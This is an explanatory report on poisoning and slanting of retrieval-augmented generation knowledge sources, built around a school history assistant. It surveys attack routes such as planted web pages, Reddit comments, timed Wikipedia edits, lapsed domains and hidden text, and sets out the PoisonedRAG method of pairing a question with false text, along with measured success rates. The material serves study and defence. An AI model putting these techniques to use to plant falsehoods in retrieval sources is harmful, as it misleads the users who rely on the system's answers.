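# Poisoned and slanted knowledge sources in retrieval-augmented generation

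## How retrieved documents reach a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. A search component finds the passages in a collection of documents that best match the question and gives them to the model to read before it answers. The collection, or knowledge source, may be a set of textbooks, a company's files or the open web. Search engines that write summaries, medical question-answering tools and teaching chatbots all use RAG.

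Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which joined a text generator to an index of Wikipedia. One of their experiments shows both the appeal of the method and its weakness. They asked the system who held 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia index from each date. When the index matched the year in question, the system got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the 2018 index it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 index only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage that swapping the index changed the answers without retraining the model, and described the index as a memory that people can read and write.

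Attackers can also write to the knowledge source. Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering text there to change the system's answers. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that an attacker can do this without touching the model or the user's prompt. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 describe attacks that work mainly by putting content into the knowledge source before any search takes place.

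### From a shelf of documents to an answer

Suppose a school has a history assistant built from standard parts. It can search the school's textbooks, the notes and worksheets that teachers upload, and a list of web pages that a member of staff has selected. A pupil types a question and gets a few paragraphs back.

Before anyone submits a query, software converts every file to plain text and cuts it into passages. Lewis and colleagues used passages of 100 words, which gave them 21 million from Wikipedia. OpenAI's file-search tool defaults to passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. With that much overlap, any sentence away from the ends of a document appears in two passages, so an altered sentence has two chances to be retrieved. Cutting can also separate a claim from its context. If a textbook reprints a wartime leaflet,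 the leaflet may end up in one passage and the sentence that identifies it as propaganda in another.

An encoder, which is a neural network, then turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers that serves as a position in space. Developers train encoders so that a question and a passage that answers it land close together, even if they share few words. The system stores the embeddings in an index. When a question comes in, the encoder embeds that too, and the retriever scores the passages by how close they lie to it. In the notation of Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, slightly adapted, the retriever returns

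$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \operatorname{Top}_k\big\{\,\sigma(E(q),E(p_i)) : p_i \in \mathcal{D}\,\big\}$$

where *q* is the question, 𝒟 is the knowledge source with its passages *p*₁ to *p*_N, *E* is the encoder, and σ is a measure of similarity such as the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. Top-k keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. (Some retrievers use one encoder for questions and another for passages.) The formula has no term for whether a passage is true, who wrote it or when.

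Many systems also match words directly. Lewis and colleagues compared their retriever with BM25, a long-established formula that scores passages by word overlap. BM25 did better at checking factual claims, perhaps because they contain many names, and worse on the other tasks. OpenAI's tool ran a keyword search and an embedding search together. It also rewrote users' questions and split complicated ones into several searches, so a search may rank passages against wording the user never typed.

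A reranker may then reorder the passages the retriever found. The retriever embeds the question and each passage separately, whereas a reranker reads them together. This takes longer but, according to *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), gives more precise results than comparing embeddings. Because the reranker still scores relevance, a false passage that directly addresses the question can rank highly at this stage too.

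Finally, software pastes the surviving passages, the question and the operator's standing instructions into a single text, the context, and the generator writes its answer from that:

$$y = F(q,\,R(q,\mathcal{D}),\,P)$$

with *F* for the generator, *P* for the instructions and *y* for the answer. The order of pasting matters when passages conflict, though the evidence on direction is mixed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that the seven models they tested lean towards earlier evidence. *MillStone* (2025) cites an older experiment in which larger models favoured later evidence. An operator who wants the textbook to prevail therefore cannot just put it first and assume that this helps. It depends on the model.

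### One question, six passages and a seventh

Suppose a pupil asks what caused the Great Famine in Ireland, and the assistant uses *k* = 5. The knowledge source has only six passages related to the question. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Origin | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Blight destroys the potato crop | Textbook | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Planted passage naming a false cause | Selected web page | 0.84 | – | 2 |
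| B. Why poor tenants lived on potatoes | Textbook | 0.82 | 2 | 3 |
| C. Timeline, 1845–1852 | Teacher's upload | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| D. Deaths and emigration | Selected web page | 0.75 | 4 | 5 |
| E. Food exports and government relief policy | Teacher's upload | 0.71 | 5 | 6 (out) |
| F. Land reform after the famine | Textbook | 0.64 | 6 (out) | 7 (out) |

At first the model reads passages A to E. Then someone edits one of the selected web pages to add a passage that is worded much like the question and names a false cause. The new passage scores 0.84, ranks second and pushes E out of the top five.

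With one passage, the attacker has added a false cause to the context and displaced E, which held the only material on food exports and relief policy, the most disputed part of the subject. Losing E would slant the answer even if the planted passage were accurate. The planted passage only had to score above 0.71, the lowest score among the original five. Raising *k* to 6 would bring E back, but the planted passage would stay.

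### Why retrieved text carries weight

Language models hold a good deal of history in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but this may not stop a strong model from repeating a false cause of the famine. In the simplest tests, models mostly repeat the false statements they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence in front of each of 450 factual questions, largely about films, books and the people behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. GPT-5.5 had answered 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, so it often gave false answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

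The instructions in the prompt made the biggest difference. In a further test on 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told them to rely on their own knowledge, the three commercial models followed the false sentence only 6–12% of the time. The two openly downloadable models still followed it more often, Llama 4 Maverick in 51% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 71%.

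This is a problem for anyone who runs a RAG system. A school, for example, wants answers from its own textbooks and will probably tell the assistant to use them, which comes close to the condition in which the model always followed the false sentence. The opposite instruction would protect against planted passages but defeat the purpose of having a knowledge source. Jeripity Venkata suggests a compromise, telling the model to check claims from unverified sources against its own knowledge, but did not try it against an attacker. The experiment was also much simpler than a working system, since it gave the model one blunt false sentence and no genuine passages.

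Results are less extreme when the context contains more passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested models only on questions they could already answer. When every retrieved passage was wrong, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 57% of cases and Llama-3.1 in 56%. Even when only one passage in three was wrong, they did so more often than with clean retrieval. Both models are now old, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

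Models also make the opposite mistake of ignoring retrieved evidence in favour of what they learned in training. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) broke questions into facets, the separate points that an answer has to cover, and found that three models did this on 28.4% of facets in medical questions and 42.3% in HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The paper attributes the HotpotQA figure to how thoroughly training data cover such material. Jeripity Venkata found a similar pattern. After GPT-5.5 had committed to an answer, a contradicting sentence overturned it for 94.6% of obscure facts but only 71.0% of well-known ones.

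For the history assistant, this suggests that famous dates have some protection and the local history a teacher uploads has very little. But the school most needed retrieval for local history, because the model's own knowledge of it is weakest.

This deference has benefits as well as risks. A model that gave its documents less weight would miss the corrected edition and this year's syllabus. In the medical questions of *Facet-Level Tracing*, retrieved evidence helped on 38.1% of facets. When Lewis and colleagues asked people to compare 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, the judges found RAG's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the question from the generator alone more factual in 7.1%. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, add that retrieval lowers costs because an operator can keep a system current without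 retraining it. Both these benefits and poisoning depend on the model following a document over what it learned in training.

### What counts as poisoning

A wrong answer from the assistant can have several causes, and the remedies differ.

Poisoning of training data happens earlier, when an attacker gets text into the material a developer uses to train a model. For example, some training sets are lists of web addresses, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The effect is then stored in the model's parameters and reaches every organisation that uses the model. The school can remove a planted passage from its own knowledge source if it knows which passage to remove, but it cannot undo the poisoning of training data by deleting a file.

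Prompt injection works through commands. A retrieved page might tell the model to ignore the pupil's question and do something else. This can succeed because, as NIST explains, data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. Sources differ on how prompt injection relates to poisoning. NIST classifies poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, since in both cases the attacker controls something the model reads. Tran and colleagues separate the two because a poisoned document supplies misleading evidence, while an injected one carries instructions. Their distinction is more useful to a defender. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) notes that detectors catch injected instructions at high rates. But a filter that looks for commands will find none in a paragraph that just gives the wrong cause of a famine.

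Language models also make errors without an attacker or a bad document. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) measured how often legal RAG systems produced claims that their sources did not support. The best combination, BM25 with GPT-5, had an answer-level hallucination rate of 20.1% on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and 8.3% on a civil-law set. The worst rate for any system was 48.3%. Anyone who plants a test passage and counts wrong answers therefore needs to know the error rate without that passage. When a single answer is wrong, the error probably came from the knowledge source if a retrieved passage contains the false claim, and from the model if none does.

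The 2026 list of top risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also separates these causes. It has different entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, misinformation, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. One bad answer about the famine could plausibly fall under more than one entry.

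Pollution is the broad term for false, harmful or low-quality text in a knowledge source, whether or not anyone put it there deliberately. A teacher's worksheet with a wrong date and an outdated textbook that nobody withdrew are both accidental pollution. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in the previous list, also covered both intentional and unintentional harm. The retriever scores accidental and planted falsehoods in the same way, so an operator who looks only for attackers will miss much of what misleads pupils.

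Semantic manipulation means changing the meaning or slant of the retrieved evidence through selection, wording or emphasis, with or without false statements. Suppose somebody uploads four accurate, well-written passages about potato blight, each scoring above 0.80. Only A and B from the original six can then keep a place, and one of the new passages is left out. The pupil gets an answer that presents the famine as a purely natural disaster, even though every sentence in the context is true. This is also poisoning if the uploader wanted that result, but not if they simply liked writing about plant disease, though the answer is the same in both cases. Xu and colleagues list several attacks designed to steer stance or emotion in this general way.

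### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues write the attacker's goal as maximising this quantity. For *M* target questions, with *R*ᵢ the answer that the attacker wants for question *i* and *y*ᵢ the answer that the system gives,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i = R_i\,]$$

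where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If an attacker targets 50 questions and gets the desired answer on 30, the ASR is 60%. To score at all, a planted passage generally has to reach the top-k and then prevail over whatever else the model reads or knows. The measure leaves out some real damage. A different wrong answer counts as a failed attack, and so does a refusal, although the pupil is no better off. It also fits slanted answers badly, because they seldom reduce to one phrase that a program can match.

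An ASR means little unless a paper states what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker knows the internals of a component and a black-box attacker does not, but sources apply these terms differently. NIST defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the whole system, a black-box attacker as having little or none, and a gray-box attacker as having something in between. Zou and colleagues apply the terms only to the retriever. Their white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters but can't see the genuine passages or query the language model, so NIST would presumably call this attacker gray-box. Their black-box setting is stricter than NIST's because the attacker can't query the retriever, while NIST allows queries.

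White-box results for retrievers often apply under ordinary conditions. Zou and colleagues point to ChatRTX, a RAG program from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose default retriever anyone can download. Similarly, if a school builds its assistant on a public retriever, an attacker who learns or guesses which one it uses can score draft passages on their own copy before planting any.

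## Who can put text into the knowledge source

To plant a passage, an attacker must be able to write to a place the assistant reads. An operator can find these places by tracing each passage in the index back to its original file or page, the location from which the loader (the software that collects documents) fetched it, and the people who can change what is there.

More people can usually put text into the knowledge source than the operator had in mind. A staff member chose the addresses of the history assistant's web pages, but the site owners decide what the pages contain, and readers can add to any page that has a comment section. For each location, the operator should record what access it takes to change the text, how long a bad text would last, and who would notice it. The operator should record how long it would last on the site and in the assistant's index separately, because a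 site may correct an error within the hour while the index keeps the old version until the loader next visits.

### Open web pages

Anyone can publish a web page without permission, and AI tools can pick it up quickly. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. He recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that this took him 20 minutes. Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, though Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain tested a single claim that no other page was likely to contradict, so his test can't show how often this works.

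In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same 120 questions to ten AI search tools and collected 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin, a Chinese assistant) of its citations. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and found only low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

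In April 2026 they posted articles on nine such platforms about a concept and a product they had invented, and an opinion on an already widely discussed subject. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers as markers that the researchers could recognise if an answer repeated them.

| Topic | Tools that cited the posts within seven days | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a marker |
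|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table count only answers that came after a tool had first cited one of the posts. Across all tools, topics and days, 17.5% of answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a marker. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, counted four tools because he included only those that mainly serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity. Of those four, only Perplexity cited the opinion posts, and it repeated none of their markers. None of the four cited the product.

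Competition from existing pages probably explains some of the difference. But the product was as new to the web as the concept, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. Questions about what to buy may bring in pages about real rivals. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause. They tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, and nine produced at least one citation or marker. If the history assistant searched the open web, I would expect answers about the causes of the Great Famine to be hard to capture this way, and answers about one village's part in it to be much easier.

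Where a post appeared mattered more than how many posts there were. In all five matched comparisons, the tools picked up an article on a platform they often cited before its twin on a platform they rarely cited. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts to get a first mention, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got none within a week. These results are hard to reconcile with Germain's success on a personal site that, as he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, doesn't get much traffic. Perhaps search engines had already indexed his site, or perhaps nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists.

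A page can keep appearing in answers after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues took down all their articles after 11 days, and some tools were still citing them when the experiment ended four days later.

Companies already sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimization (GEO). For $14, a vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes about a research topic that Liu and colleagues had made up. The Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them within the next hour. This was a single purchase, so it is little evidence of the usual success rate. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes a network of accounts that publish paid articles on platforms that Chinese assistants search. Its researchers found the network by ordering articles for a fictitious company and following the accounts that published them.

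Some open platforms also look more authoritative than they are. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put two papers about it on a preprint server, a site where researchers post work before peer review. NDTV reports that within weeks, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, and Perplexity gave a figure for how common it was. A school that approved every site hosting academic papers would have let these two papers into its knowledge source.

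### Comments on other people's pages

Adding a comment to a page that AI tools already read takes less work than getting a new page noticed. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* by giving three open-source deep-research agents 176 questions on 11 topics. These agents run many web searches for one question and write a report with citations. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users write the content, most often Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic, so an attacker would not need to guess a user's exact wording.

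The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words praising an invented business or product to the snippet for one page. The agents' reports named the invented business or product in 22% to 37% of runs. The paper's more prominent range, 38% to 51%, covers only the runs in which the search returned the altered page. Adding the words directly to the snippet made the attack easier, because a snippet has only about 25 words and a real search engine might not choose to show the new comment. When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, 18% to 31% of reports still named the invented business or product.

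The researchers attacked only the three open-source agents, all running the now old GPT-4o-mini. For the commercial products, they could only count citations. User-written sites accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent, so the exposure of commercial tools probably varies a great deal. News coverage in June went further than the experiment, with Antipov (2026) naming ChatGPT in the headline *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?").

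People do attempt such attacks in practice. After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that they were a target and changed how they moderate. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports mentioned a nonexistent compound. They did not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation. Reddit says it acts against spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, according to Antipov, but a moderator can easily miss a few words in an otherwise ordinary comment.

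The history assistant has this problem even though it does not search Reddit. If the loader saves everything on a selected page, it saves the comments along with the article, and the staff member who approved the article may never have seen them.

### Wiki edits and the 6.5% estimate

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers undo a lot of vandalism within minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Work on RAG poisoning often cites this estimate, but the paper is about training data, and the estimate depends on an assumption about timing.

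Developers rarely train on the live version of Wikipedia. They use snapshots of the whole site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. Copying the English edition takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when a given article will be copied and edit it shortly beforehand. Once copied, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it on the site ten minutes later.

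Such an edit can fail by coming too late, after the copy, or too early, so that somebody reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues put a lower bound on the share of edits that avoid both:

$$\mathcal{A}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\big)\cdot\big(1-\mathbb{1}[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\text{low}}]\big)$$

Here *D* is the set of articles, *t̂*ᵢ is the predicted copying time of article *i*, and *a* is how far the attacker shifts the edit from that prediction. The true copying time lies between a low and a high bound. The first bracket is the probability that the edit is still there at the latest possible copying time. The second is 1 if the edit comes no later than the earliest possible copying time, and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of *a*, the result was 0.065.

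Carlini and colleagues estimate that if an attacker made one well-timed edit to every Wikipedia article, at least 6.5% of the articles in the snapshot would contain the bad text. They based this on 18 months of edit records, without editing any articles themselves. In those records, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They expect that limits on editing and bans on IP addresses would keep a real attacker below 6.5%. But the estimate could also be too low, because it allows only one attempt per article and takes its reversion times only from edits that somebody reverted. Across 35 other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

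Plausible falsehoods can last far longer than vandalism. Zhang and colleagues mention the Zhemao hoaxes, hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that one editor wrote for Chinese Wikipedia. They went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022.

The timing problem carries over to any RAG system that works from stored copies. In Carlini and colleagues' data, about half of reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, so an assistant that fetches the live article for each question would be exposed to most vandalism only briefly. But if an assistant reloads its articles every Sunday night, an edit that is live at that moment stays in the index for a week, even if it is soon reverted.

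### Shared datasets and lists of addresses

When a shared dataset consists of web addresses, an attacker can control part of its content by buying some of the listed domains, a risk NIST warns about for training data. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

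The history assistant's list of selected pages has the same weakness on a small scale. If a local history society closes and its domain lapses, a stranger can buy the domain, and the loader will keep fetching pages from an address a teacher approved years earlier. Fraudsters already use the names of closed organisations. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands. Risky shopping sites, some posing as retailers that had closed, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of those answers recommended the site as a place to shop.

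Comparing each page with a stored fingerprint of the approved version would reveal a change of owner, but it would also flag every harmless update. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image dataset from 2018. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

A school may also import a whole dataset, such as a bank of exam questions or a collection of transcribed letters. The school then depends on whatever checks the maintainers made, because nobody there is likely to read thousands of entries.

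### Uploads, hidden text and insiders

Only someone with a teacher's account can upload to the history assistant, which keeps most strangers out. But someone with no access to the school can put a worksheet on a free resource-sharing site, where a teacher may find it, like it and upload it. The file may then stay for years, since schools have little reason to clear out old worksheets. A pupil or a colleague who teaches the same topic might spot an error, but they won't necessarily know that the assistant is using the file.

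Reading the worksheet first does not always help, because a file can contain text that people never see. A loader usually extracts the stored characters without displaying the document, so white text on a white background reaches the index, as does text behind a picture or outside the visible page. Depending on the loader, the index may also include speaker notes, tracked changes, old comments and image descriptions. Web pages can contain hidden text in the same way.

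The usual advice to check the source also fails when the text is hidden. A pupil who opens the cited worksheet will find nothing about the false cause of the famine and will probably conclude that the model made it up. The operator might conclude the same. To find the hidden sentence, someone has to look at the extracted passage that the model received.

Most hidden text is added without malicious intent. A scanned textbook, for example, often has an invisible layer of machine-read text behind the picture of each page so that people can search it. If the scanning software misread 1845 as 1345, readers see the correct date on the page but the assistant gets the wrong one. Comparing the extracted text with the visible text is therefore worthwhile even for a school that doubts anyone would attack it.

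Insiders can add text most easily. A teacher, a technician or a supplier's support engineer may have permission to add and replace files, and anyone who steals one of their passwords has the same access. We can learn little about insiders from research on poisoning. Carlini and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the people who maintain and distribute a dataset are honest. An insider's text stays in the source until somebody reviews the files, and an insider who can also edit the upload records may be able to remove the evidence. A colleague is most likely to notice, provided the system records who changed what and someone other than the uploader reads the record.

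### Pollution from AI-generated pages

Much bad or derivative text gets into knowledge sources without an attacker. Website owners, for example, use language models to write articles that rank well in search. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as such pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, wrote 20 more articles per question by combining some of those pages and including their distinctive keywords. They added these articles one at a time and ranked the growing pool both with BM25 and with a language model.

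| AI-generated share of the pool | Share of BM25's top ten | Share of the language model's top ten | Answer accuracy with BM25 | Answer accuracy with the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

The generated pages were overrepresented in the top ten results, yet accuracy hardly changed. This is less surprising given that a stronger model judged 67% of the generated articles correct, against 52% of the original pages. But the system lost independent evidence, which an operator who tracked only accuracy would miss. Ten passages that restate the same few originals look like ten sources that agree, and an error in one original can appear in several of them.

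In a second version, the model wrote articles without the original pages and then replaced facts with plausible wrong ones. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they took 19% of BM25's top ten and less than 0.1% of the language model's top ten. The answers almost never cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues call BM25's result a critical vulnerability, which seems strong because the false articles' share of the top ten was far below their share of the pool. Unlike the first set, however, these articles did not borrow keywords from the competing pages, and the researchers did not simulate a skilled attacker, so the result is weak evidence that ranking will keep deliberate falsehoods out.

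Teachers can bring the same kind of pollution into a closed collection. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a famine worksheet and uploads the result adds AI-generated text under a trusted name. If the chatbot drew on web pages that the assistant also uses, the assistant will find the same claims again in the worksheet, where a teacher seems to have confirmed them.

### Closed sources and open web search

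A closed, curated source has few writers, and the school knows who they are. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on RAG systems often rely on the attacker having write access, which is unrealistic for many such collections. If the system searches the open web, anyone can add text, and the school can't list the writers or delete what they publish.

A curated source is harder to get into than the open web, but bad text that does get in may have less competition and can last longer. A planted passage on the open web has to compete with everything else on its subject. In a small collection it may compete with only a handful of passages, as the seventh passage did in the famine example. Closed collections also have fewer people checking them. Thousands of volunteers look over changes to Wikipedia, while a school's worksheet folder may go unread for a year.

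Leaving out the open web also has a drawback, since the system has fewer pages to draw on. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written sites for one of their agents, the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An automatic quality score barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they doubt that the score measures what users' first-hand accounts add. Such accounts probably matter less for a school history course than for a question about cancelling a broadband contract.

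The selected web pages fall between the two. If the loader refetches them, outsiders can still change the text after a teacher has approved it. Storing the approved copies would prevent this, but those copies would miss later corrections. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a history syllabus, since few of the pages need to be current to the day.

### Routes into the history assistant

The lifetimes below are judgements for a school that refetches its selected pages every week and has no regular review of uploads.

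| Route | Access it takes | How long the text lasts | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner changes a selected web page | Control of the site | Until the owner corrects it and the loader returns, or indefinitely | A member of staff who rereads the page |
| Comment under a selected page | Usually a free account | Until a moderator deletes it and the loader returns | The site's moderators, if it has any |
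| Edit to a selected Wikipedia article | None for most articles | Often minutes on the site, but up to a week in the index; years for a subtle error | Volunteer editors |
| Purchase of a lapsed domain on the list | The price of the domain | As long as the address stays on the list | Anyone who opens the link, which may be nobody |
| Worksheet from a sharing site or chatbot | A teacher willing to upload it | Years | A colleague or pupil who knows the topic |
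| Hidden text in an uploaded file | The same as for the worksheet | As long as the file | Only someone who reads the extracted text |
| Imported dataset | Permission to contribute to it, or control of an address it lists | Until the school imports a corrected version | The maintainers or another user |
| Insider or stolen staff account | Permission to upload or replace files | Until someone reviews the files | A colleague who checks the upload record |
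| Open web search, if the school switches it on | An account on a site that the search tool often cites | As long as the page is up, and possibly days after its deletion | Moderators of the site, but probably nobody at the school |

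## How a planted falsehood is retrieved and believed

To change an answer, a planted passage has to rank among the top-k retrieved passages and then outweigh both the other passages and what the model learned in training. Zou and colleagues designed their PoisonedRAG attack, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, around these two requirements. Researchers still compare new attacks with it.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

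In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses *M* questions, picks a false answer to each, and adds *n* passages per question to the knowledge source. The problem is to find the set of planted passages *G* that gives the highest ASR:

$$\max_{G}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[F\big(q_i,\,R(q_i,\mathcal{D}\cup G),\,P\big)=R_i\big],\qquad |G|=M\cdot n$$

Here 𝒟 ∪ *G* is the knowledge source after the attack. As before, *R*(·) is the retriever, *F* is the generator, *P* is the operator's instructions, and *R*ᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for question *q*ᵢ.

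The attacker has no direct way to solve this. In the setting that Zou and colleagues studied, the attacker cannot see the genuine passages or query the generator. Even with full access to a large model, calculating the best wording would be very expensive. They therefore replaced the problem with two simpler requirements for each planted passage *p*:

$$p\in R(q_i,\mathcal{D}\cup G)\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(q_i,\{p\},P)=R_i$$

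The retrieval condition requires the planted passage to rank among the top k results for the question. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when given only that passage. An attacker who wants the model to follow a command or refuse to answer, rather than give a false answer, must meet much the same retrieval condition but a different generation condition.

Only the retrieval condition is strictly necessary, although Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. A passage that produces the false answer on its own may fail when retrieved with four genuine ones, and a passage too weak to produce it alone may succeed alongside others. The generation condition is useful mainly because an attacker can test it without access to the target. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write each false text, about 30 words long, and then checked whether a model given that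 text produced the false answer. They needed fewer than three attempts on average.

A planted passage must be retrieved and then believed, and these two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to "What caused the Great Famine in Ireland?" is that question itself, but a passage that only repeats the question contains no answer for the model to use. A persuasive paragraph about a false cause may share too little wording with the question to outrank a textbook passage. PoisonedRAG meets both conditions by joining two pieces of text, one for each. When the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the piece meant for retrieval is just the question.

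### What PoisonedRAG showed

The main experiment used Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with a knowledge source of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions, and the retriever passed the five passages it ranked highest to the model. They also planted passages that met only one of the conditions.

| Content of the planted passages | Retrieval F1 | ASR |
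|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.00 | 3% |
| Nonsense text tuned to the retriever | 0.99 | 1% |
| Text tuned to make a model give the false answer | 0.00 | 2% |
| False text alone | 0.48 | 69% |
| The question and false text together | 0.96 | 97% |

F1 combines precision, the share of the top five passages that the attacker planted, with recall, the share of the planted passages that reached the top five. With five planted passages and five places, the two are equal, so F1 is the share of places that planted passages took. False text alone took an average of 2.4 of the five places, which was enough for the attack to succeed on 69% of questions. With the question added to the false text, the planted passages took nearly all five places.

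In a 2023 forerunner to PoisonedRAG, Zhong, Huang, Wettig and Chen showed that meaningless strings of characters, tuned to a particular retriever, could reach the top results for all kinds of questions. This gives an attacker control of the context, but the model cannot take an answer from gibberish, so the attacker cannot control what it answers.

Passages that contain only the question can also do harm, although the table counts them as a failed attack. They took all five places and left the model with no genuine passage to read. A school could cause a smaller version of this problem by accident. If a teacher uploads a revision sheet with 20 questions about the famine and no answers, parts of it may outrank the textbook whenever a pupil asks a similar question.

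The 97% figure mostly reflects how easily planted passages reach the top five. It is weaker evidence that models choose false text over true text, because nearly all the retrieved passages were planted (F1 of 0.96) and the model had almost nothing genuine to compare them with. Zou and colleagues also tried retrieving more passages than they had planted. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the ASR fell from 99% with five retrieved passages to 41% with 50, which is still high given that only about one passage in ten was false.

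The HotpotQA results also show that a falsehood may need no special preparation. False text alone had an F1 of 0.99 and succeeded on every question, so adding the question to it could not raise its success rate. Probably few Wikipedia passages address such a specific combination of facts as directly as the false text did. Similarly, an honest mistake in a worksheet on one village's history may be retrieved and believed because nothing else in the knowledge source answers the question.

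Several things that might seem to protect a system made little difference:

- **Hiding the retriever.** Attackers who knew the retriever's parameters also reached 97% on Natural Questions, so the knowledge gained them nothing.
- **A larger knowledge source.** With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box ASR was still 95%. A planted passage competes only with the passages closest to the question, so millions of passages about other subjects do not dilute it.
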